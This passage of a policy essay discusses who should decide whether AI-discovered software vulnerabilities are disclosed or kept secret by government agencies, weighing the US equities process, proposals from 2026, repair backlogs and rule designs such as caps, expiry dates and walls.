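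The main obstacle to renewing the 2015 law is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He has vowed to block renewal unless the bill bars the agency CISA from countering online disinformation, a subject the 2015 law does not cover. The Record reported that the House's annual defence bill contained an extension and the Senate's draft did not.

As of 5 December, the law was due to expire on 11 December. Under its own terms, information that companies share before it expires stays protected. If it lapsed, companies could still send zero-days to Gold Eagle, but they would lose the law's protection from lawsuits, and the law would not limit how agencies may use those flaws.

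## Proposals for who should decide, and by what rule

Renewing the 2015 law would make companies more willing to send flaws to Gold Eagle, but it would not settle who decides what happens to those flaws, or on what grounds. During 2026, former officials, security companies, think tanks and members of Congress proposed changes. Most of the proposals would have the government organise the checking and repair of flaws, while fewer deal with flaws that an agency would rather keep secret.

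### The proposals of 2026

In September, Michael Daniel and Jason Healey called for replacing the VEP. Daniel once chaired its board, and Healey reconstructed much of its history. They argued that the US government must change how it decides which flaws to keep for offensive use, because AI will soon find so many. Their complaint is about the process, since they describe offensive operations as something most governments carry out.

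Rapid7, a security company, also wants the VEP updated, but its *Modernizing Global Vulnerability Standards For The Age Of AI* (2026) does not specify how. The paper is more specific about how to rank flaws. CISA's list of exploited flaws includes a flaw only after somebody has confirmed an attack, and a widely used scoring system predicts attacks from attackers' past behavior. Rapid7 would add three things to the record of an AI-found flaw: whether an AI system has demonstrated a working exploit, whether attackers could combine the flaw with others, and how an owner can tell if the faulty code is reachable on a particular system. An equities board could use the same information when it estimates how much harm a secret flaw could do.

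In May, 35 House members from both parties asked the National Cyber Director for a plan to receive, verify and rank AI-generated reports, according to MeriTalk. The clearinghouse that President Trump ordered three weeks later covers part of that request. The lawmakers also wanted a framework for officials to sort sensitive findings, such as exploit code and chains of flaws, into those the public may see, those only trusted defenders may see, and those that stay inside government. They presented this as protection against misuse. But the last group could include a flaw that the software's maker is never told about, and an agency could use that label to keep the flaw without a vote or a yearly review.

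*Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, focuses on repair. It proposes making the executive branch a clearinghouse and having Congress pay for work at open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities. CISA would design a national system for tracking break-ins, then hand the routine data work to a new federally funded research centre. The executive summary doesn't include a rule for when an agency may keep a flaw secret.

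In *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, written a week after the Mythos announcement, the security technologist Bruce Schneier thought Anthropic had acted responsibly in holding the model back. But he objected to a private firm making "unilateral decisions" about which infrastructure gets defended first, because it will miss things, and the patients of a hospital with an overlooked flaw had no say in those decisions. He asked for independent audits under globally coordinated frameworks, mandatory publication of aggregate performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

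Anthropic's dashboard now shows some of the figures Schneier wanted, but the false-alarm rate among unchecked candidates is still unknown, and the company chooses what to publish.

Melissa Hathaway, a former White House cybersecurity adviser, calls for a broader effort, coordinated nationally and internationally, by governments, software vendors, infrastructure operators and emergency response organisations, with sustained investment in automated repair. The abstract of her article, which Schneier (2026) reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, also discusses the growing tension between offensive and defensive interests.

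The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a non-profit, has worked on the shared records that whoever decides would rely on. In *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed to the US standards agency four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system. Leiserson (2026), in *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, then told two House subcommittees that the country needs "Congressional leadership to shore up our institutions".

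There is wide agreement that organisations need help with the volume of new flaws. Even the Internet Governance Project, which opposes a government clearinghouse, reported broad support at a June panel for some institution to assist those facing dozens a day.

### Six possible deciders

| Decider | Capacity | Technical knowledge | Conflict of interest | Accountability | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
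| AI developer | Finds thousands, checks a fraction | Strong on the finding, weaker on how people use the code | Sells to governments and to some of the affected vendors | Customers, shareholders and its own published policy | Can report almost anywhere |
| Maintainer | Often a few volunteers | Best on the code, little view of who runs it | May prefer a lower grade and a later deadline | Users, informally | Worldwide |
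| Present US board | Monthly meetings | Strong on intelligence value and federal systems | Members include agencies that exploit flaws | The president and congressional committees, mostly in secret | US agencies only |
| Civilian agency such as CISA | Depends on its budget and staffing | Good on infrastructure, weak on intelligence value | Leans towards disclosure | Congress and the public | US, plus voluntary partners |
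| Independent statutory board | None until Congress pays for it | Has to borrow experts | Low, if members have no ties to agencies or vendors | A statute, public reports and possibly courts | US only |
| International body | Slow to create and to act | Depends on what members share | Members keep zero-days of their own | Weak, through governments | Wide on paper |

The developer already decides about most of the flaws its own staff find. It also knows how many runs its model needed to find a flaw. No agency can easily learn this number, which is a clue to how soon others will find the flaw. But Schneier argues that models do best on code resembling their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and worst on industrial controls, medical devices and regional banking software. A developer that sets priorities from its model's findings may therefore neglect the equipment whose failure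 would hurt people most. Schneier proposes giving specialists in those fields access to the model, because an attacker with the same expertise could also get more out of it.

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, doubts that anyone can control such findings for long. He thinks language models now match almost any security researcher. Attackers and maintainers can both run them, so he argues that a private report no longer brings rare knowledge and that embargoes matter much less than they did. If he is right, a developer or agency that stays silent gains only the time until somebody else runs the same search. His argument is weaker for software that few people can obtain, such as the software inside a military radio.

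Maintainers have a good claim to decide when a fix is ready and whom to warn first, and OpenAI's five-stage plan gives them that choice. Authority does not give them more hours in the day. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, recorded Anthropic's totals around the start of September as 2,300 reports and 421 known patches. Combined with the dashboard's figures for May and November, those totals show how little the volume of reports affected the pace of repair:

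| Period in 2026 | New reports a week | New known patches a week |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May to about 1 September | 48 | 22 |
| About 1 September to 2 November | 313 | 23 |

Reports arrived more than six times as fast in the autumn, but patches came at almost the same rate as before. Some patches for the autumn reports had yet to appear, so the gap is probably a little smaller than these figures suggest. Large vendors also have to choose which flaws to work on. ProPublica reports that Microsoft responded to the flood of Mythos findings by concentrating on the flaws it considered most dangerous. Moussouris's firm, Luta Security, identifies writing patches and installing them as the two bottlenecks, and changing who makes the decisions would not ease either one.

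Maintainers also cannot decide what happens to a flaw that an agency has found and kept secret, because they do not know it exists. For those flaws, the present board's one real advantage is that it brings together people who know how useful a flaw is to spies and people who know how much an attack would cost a bank. Its main drawbacks are its monthly timetable and its secrecy.

A civilian agency would avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. CSIS and Rapid7 both want CISA to lead on parts of the problem, and House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) questioned why the Treasury Secretary was leading the clearinghouse instead. But a civilian agency would have to rely on the intelligence agencies to judge what a flaw is worth, and they might submit fewer flaws to it. Ian Levy gave that reason for keeping Britain's equities process inside GCHQ. A law could require agencies to submit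 the flaws they find and let inspectors check their records for missing submissions, which the civilian agency would otherwise have no way to notice.

Congress could create an independent board to hear disputes, with no part in hacking or software sales. A president could not change its rules by memo, as the White House can change the charter. The PATCH Act of 2017 would have created a board by statute, but a cabinet secretary would have chaired it, so it would not have been fully independent. Members would need security clearances and technical staff, and most people with the right experience have worked for an intelligence agency or a large vendor. IPCO's experience in Britain suggests that the board would also need a protected budget.

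An international body seems suited to software used everywhere, but it would have to include China to have worldwide reach, and every member would then learn of unpatched flaws in the others' systems. If it left China out, Chinese vendors would still have to report to their own ministry. Schneier's proposal for coordinated audits would require less of governments, because auditors could compare confirmation rates and delays without seeing any unpatched flaws.

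No candidate does well on all five tests, but they fail on different ones, which favours splitting the job. Maintainers could set the repair schedule, a civilian agency could receive the government's findings and pass them on, and a statutory board could hear the few disputes about flaws an agency wants to keep secret. The number of disputes would depend on the rule adopted.

### An illustration with 10,000 findings

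Fortune (2016) reports that after the Shadow Brokers leak, civil liberties groups asked for a separate review of every flaw, regular transparency reports, and disclosure of all flaws after a short time. Matt Tait and Dave Aitel called this "a mindbogglingly terrible idea" that would handicap American hackers against their rivals. Neither side had reason to consider the practical problem of reviewing each flaw separately when private developers use AI to find them by the thousand.

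As an illustration, suppose the government learns of 10,000 flaws and ten agencies each spend 30 minutes on every one. That takes 10,000 × 10 × 0.5 = 50,000 hours, or about 28 people working for a year. If the government received 10,000 flaws a month, the agencies would need more than 300 full-time reviewers. That monthly volume is large but no longer far-fetched, since Hendrix and Faler note that publicly disclosed flaws for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November.

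Now suppose the government automatically discloses every flaw unless an agency objects, and the agencies together may object to 1% of flaws. Reviewing those 100 flaws takes 100 × 10 × 0.5 = 500 hours.

The actual saving would be less than a hundredfold, because an agency has to look at all the flaws to choose which ones to contest. Contested flaws should also get more than half an hour of review.

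| Rule | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every agency reviews every flaw | 10,000 × 10 × 30 minutes | 50,000 |
| Automatic disclosure, 1% contested | 100 × 10 × 30 minutes | 500 |
| The same, plus one minute per agency to screen each flaw | 500 + 1,667 | 2,167 |
| Five minutes to screen each flaw, and eight hours per agency on each contested one | 8,333 + 8,000 | 16,333 |

The last version still takes only a third of the time of full review, and that time goes to the hard cases. In practice, full review would take less than 50,000 hours, because under the present charter only agencies with a stake are asked to respond.

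Under automatic disclosure, the other 9,900 flaws would not get a careful review. An agency that screens a flaw for one minute may miss that it gives access to a foreign target the agency has pursued for years, and disclosure cannot be undone once the vendor has the report. Nobody would consider whether disclosing a particular flaw might do harm, for example because the flaw has no practical fix.

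The rule also moves the backlog from the agencies to the maintainers. If all 9,900 flaws went to the open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard, and those projects kept fixing 23 a week, they would need more than eight years to fix them all. Officials would have to send reports at a pace the projects could manage. Until it sent a report, the government would be holding an unpatched flaw, much as it does when it keeps one deliberately.

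Circulating every finding to ten agencies risks leaks. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Anil Madhavapeddy (2026) described fixing a flaw in a web library for the programming language OCaml. His server logs showed attempts to exploit the flaw within minutes of his posting the proposed fix in public. He then found that his own AI agents could work out the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw. One maintainer's logs do not prove who was probing or why. But if a rough description is enough, even a one-line notice to ten agencies needs the same protection as an exploit.

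### How an agency could get round automatic disclosure

The simplest way to get around an automatic disclosure rule is to use the flaw first. Current and former officials told The Japan Times (2015) that the NSA often used flaws in attacks before telling the vendors. An agency could do the same under an automatic rule and still report that it had disclosed 99% of its findings. To prevent this, the disclosure deadline would have to be counted from when the agency's tools first flag a flaw, not from when someone submits it. Otherwise an agency could leave a useful finding unconfirmed for months.

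Agencies could also count fewer flaws, as the NSA did with the 91% disclosure figure that EFF thought deserved "an asterisk or four". A similarly narrow rule could leave out flaws that agencies buy under confidentiality agreements, so the rule would need to cover those explicitly.

An agency could raise a percentage limit by adding ordinary flaws, which AI makes cheap to find. At 1%, it could contest one more flaw for every 100 it added. Anthropic's OpenBSD search cost roughly $500 a finding, so 100 findings and the right to contest one valuable flaw would cost about $50,000. Users would gain something from the other 99 disclosures, but maintainers would have to read them. The percentage is also ambiguous. If each of the ten agencies may contest its own 1%, they could contest 1,000 flaws between them.

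An agency can delay disclosure of a flaw by objecting, even when it expects to lose. If the board meets monthly, the objection could keep the flaw undisclosed for several weeks, which may be long enough for an operation. The rule could instead require disclosure on a fixed day unless the board has voted to withhold the flaw, so that delay would work against an agency that wants secrecy.

Even honest use of the exception could leave the government with a bigger stock than it has now. If 10,000 flaws arrived each month and agencies won half of their 100 contests, they would keep 50 flaws a month, or 0.5% of the total. Within two months, the flaws kept could exceed Healey's estimate of the entire 2016 stock.

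### Classes, caps, expiry dates and walls

Officials could avoid much of this by deciding about groups of flaws in advance. A class rule might require immediate disclosure of any flaw in open-source code that hospitals or banks use, and reserve individual review for flaws in equipment used mainly abroad. One decision could then cover thousands of findings. The classes should rest on facts that an outsider could check, such as who uses the product or whether a commercially available model finds the flaw in a set number of runs. An agency could still skew the result by testing with a weak model, so the rule would have to name the model and the number of runs. Severity and expected lifetime would be poor criteria, because graders disagree about severity and nobody can reliably predict lifetime.

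An agency capped at 50 undisclosed flaws has to disclose one before it can keep a 51st, which addresses the aggregate risk that British inspectors raised. But it will disclose the flaw it values least rather than the one most dangerous to the public. For example, it might disclose a flaw in an obscure printer and keep one in a popular phone. If agencies could agree on the weights, a cap weighted by the number of exposed users would correct this.

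Expiry dates limit how long each flaw stays secret. The protection they offer depends on the yearly chance that somebody else finds the flaw. The table shows the chance that somebody else finds it before the expiry date, if the risk is steady through the year.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Three-month limit | Six-month limit | One-year limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 1.5% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 16% | 29% | 50% |

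At the 2017 rate, cutting the limit from a year to three months prevents about four rediscoveries for every hundred flaws kept, so an agency could fairly object that it was losing nine months of intelligence for little benefit. At a rediscovery rate of 50%, the same cut prevents 34. A short limit therefore makes most sense for popular software that everyone is searching with similar models, where rediscovery is more likely. A limit also caps how many flaws agencies hold at once. If they kept 50 new flaws a month, a six-month limit would hold the total to 300. An agency could try to evade the limit by replacing each expired flaw with a similar one in the same code, and a board would have to notice the similarity.

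A wall between defensive intake and offensive units would stop hackers in those units from using reports that other people had sent in for repair. A 2023 open letter on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act called for a ban on such use. The American case for a wall rests on the NSA's double role, which Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, called a "fundamental tension between attack and defense". When the agency merged its offensive and defensive directorates that year, the offensive one was roughly twice as large, and Techdirt's *To The NSA, The Word 'Security' Is Synonymous With 'Gaping, Unpatched Holes'* reported fears that it would absorb the other.

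The wall should block reports in one direction only. Offensive units would still submit the flaws they find, which addresses Levy's worry that separation would keep defenders from learning about them. But offensive units would not see reports from companies and researchers until a patch was out. This matters more under automatic disclosure, because thousands of reports might be waiting for maintainers, and any of them would be useful to a spy in the meantime.

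Such a wall would also weaken defence, because the NSA could no longer check incoming reports for flaws it already holds. A few cleared staff could compare the two lists and order disclosure when they found a match, but their office would then hold an extremely dangerous combined list. Inspectors would also struggle to prove a breach, because an offensive unit running the same commercial model might find a reported flaw by itself a week later. They would need dated search logs to confirm that it had.

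### Three flaws under three designs

The comparison below covers three of the many possible combinations of rule and decider. The first is the present board, included because its charter is in force. The second is developers' own policies, included because they govern most of the AI findings made outside government. The third follows from the split suggested above and combines automatic disclosure through a civilian agency, a wall, a statutory board for contested cases and a six-month limit on withholding any flaw.

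| Flaw | Present board | Automatic disclosure with contests | Developer's own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| In widely used open-source code | Disclosure likely, after about six business days if nobody objects | Immediate report to the maintainer, no contest allowed | Report to the maintainer, then publication at the deadline |
| Mainly in an adversary's equipment | Retention likely, reviewed after a year | Contest likely to succeed, new decision after six months | Often no finding, since Anthropic searches closed products only with permission |
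| In a product nobody maintains | Retention, or a warning to selected organisations | No maker to tell, so the agency has to warn owners | Publication at the deadline, with no patch |

A class rule against keeping flaws in widely used open-source code secret would give up little intelligence and save the board's time. The PHP flaws of August are the obvious example. If an agency had kept the critical one secret, it would have left a great many American websites exposed, and two security firms were about to learn of the flaw anyway.

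Repairing a flaw is harder than deciding what to do with it. The PHP repair took about two months. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Cooper Quintin, 2026) urges funding for open-source projects, which would probably shorten such repairs more than changing who decides would. The present board's six business days are a small part of two months, though they would matter if attackers had already found the flaw. The automatic design's wall would stop the NSA from using the report during the repair, which the present charter does not do.

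**An adversary's equipment.** Suppose an agency finds a flaw in a network switch that a Chinese company makes and Chinese ministries use, but almost nobody in the United States owns. Keeping the flaw secret would expose few Americans, as was the case with flaws in Soviet equipment during the Cold War, which involved "no significant trade-offs" according to OODA Loop. If the agency reported the flaw, China's industry ministry would have it within two days and could protect Chinese government networks before anyone warned the switch's other owners.

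This case is worth the hours that individual review takes. The board should ask whether the faulty code is confined to the switch. If the maker copied it from an open-source library that American routers also contain, the flaw belongs under the first rule, and an AI search of public code could check for this with little effort. The board should also count customers in other countries. A hospital in Kenya with the same switch is not represented in any American review, and the charter's criteria include harm to relations with foreign partners but do not plainly include harm to foreign users. An international body would count the hospital, but it could hardly keep the flaw secret from China if China were a member.

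If few outsiders can obtain the switch, the six-month limit may be stricter than the risk justifies. The rule could instead let the board renew its permission by voting again, and require disclosure of the flaw if it does not.

An AI system might find a way into a home security camera whose maker has closed. No patch will come, so the flaw could last as long as the cameras do, which makes it especially attractive to an agency. If a rule let agencies keep flaws in abandoned products, those would be the longest-lasting flaws they held, and they would be in devices that criminals already hijack to attack others. An agency that found a flaw shortly before a maker ended support could also wait a few weeks for the product to qualify, so the rule would have to go by the product's status on the day of discovery.

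Automatic disclosure has no obvious meaning when there is no maker to tell. Developers' policies provide for publication at a deadline, which warns attackers and the few owners who read security notices. Someone with money and authority needs to act before publication. A civilian agency could ask internet providers to block the cameras' exposed service, get retailers to contact buyers, and publish once the blocks are in place. CSIS wants public money for local utilities with old control systems, and the House letter asks for similar help where staff shortages slow repairs. For this camera, the useful decision is who pays to replace it, and no equities process in force makes anyone responsible for that decision.
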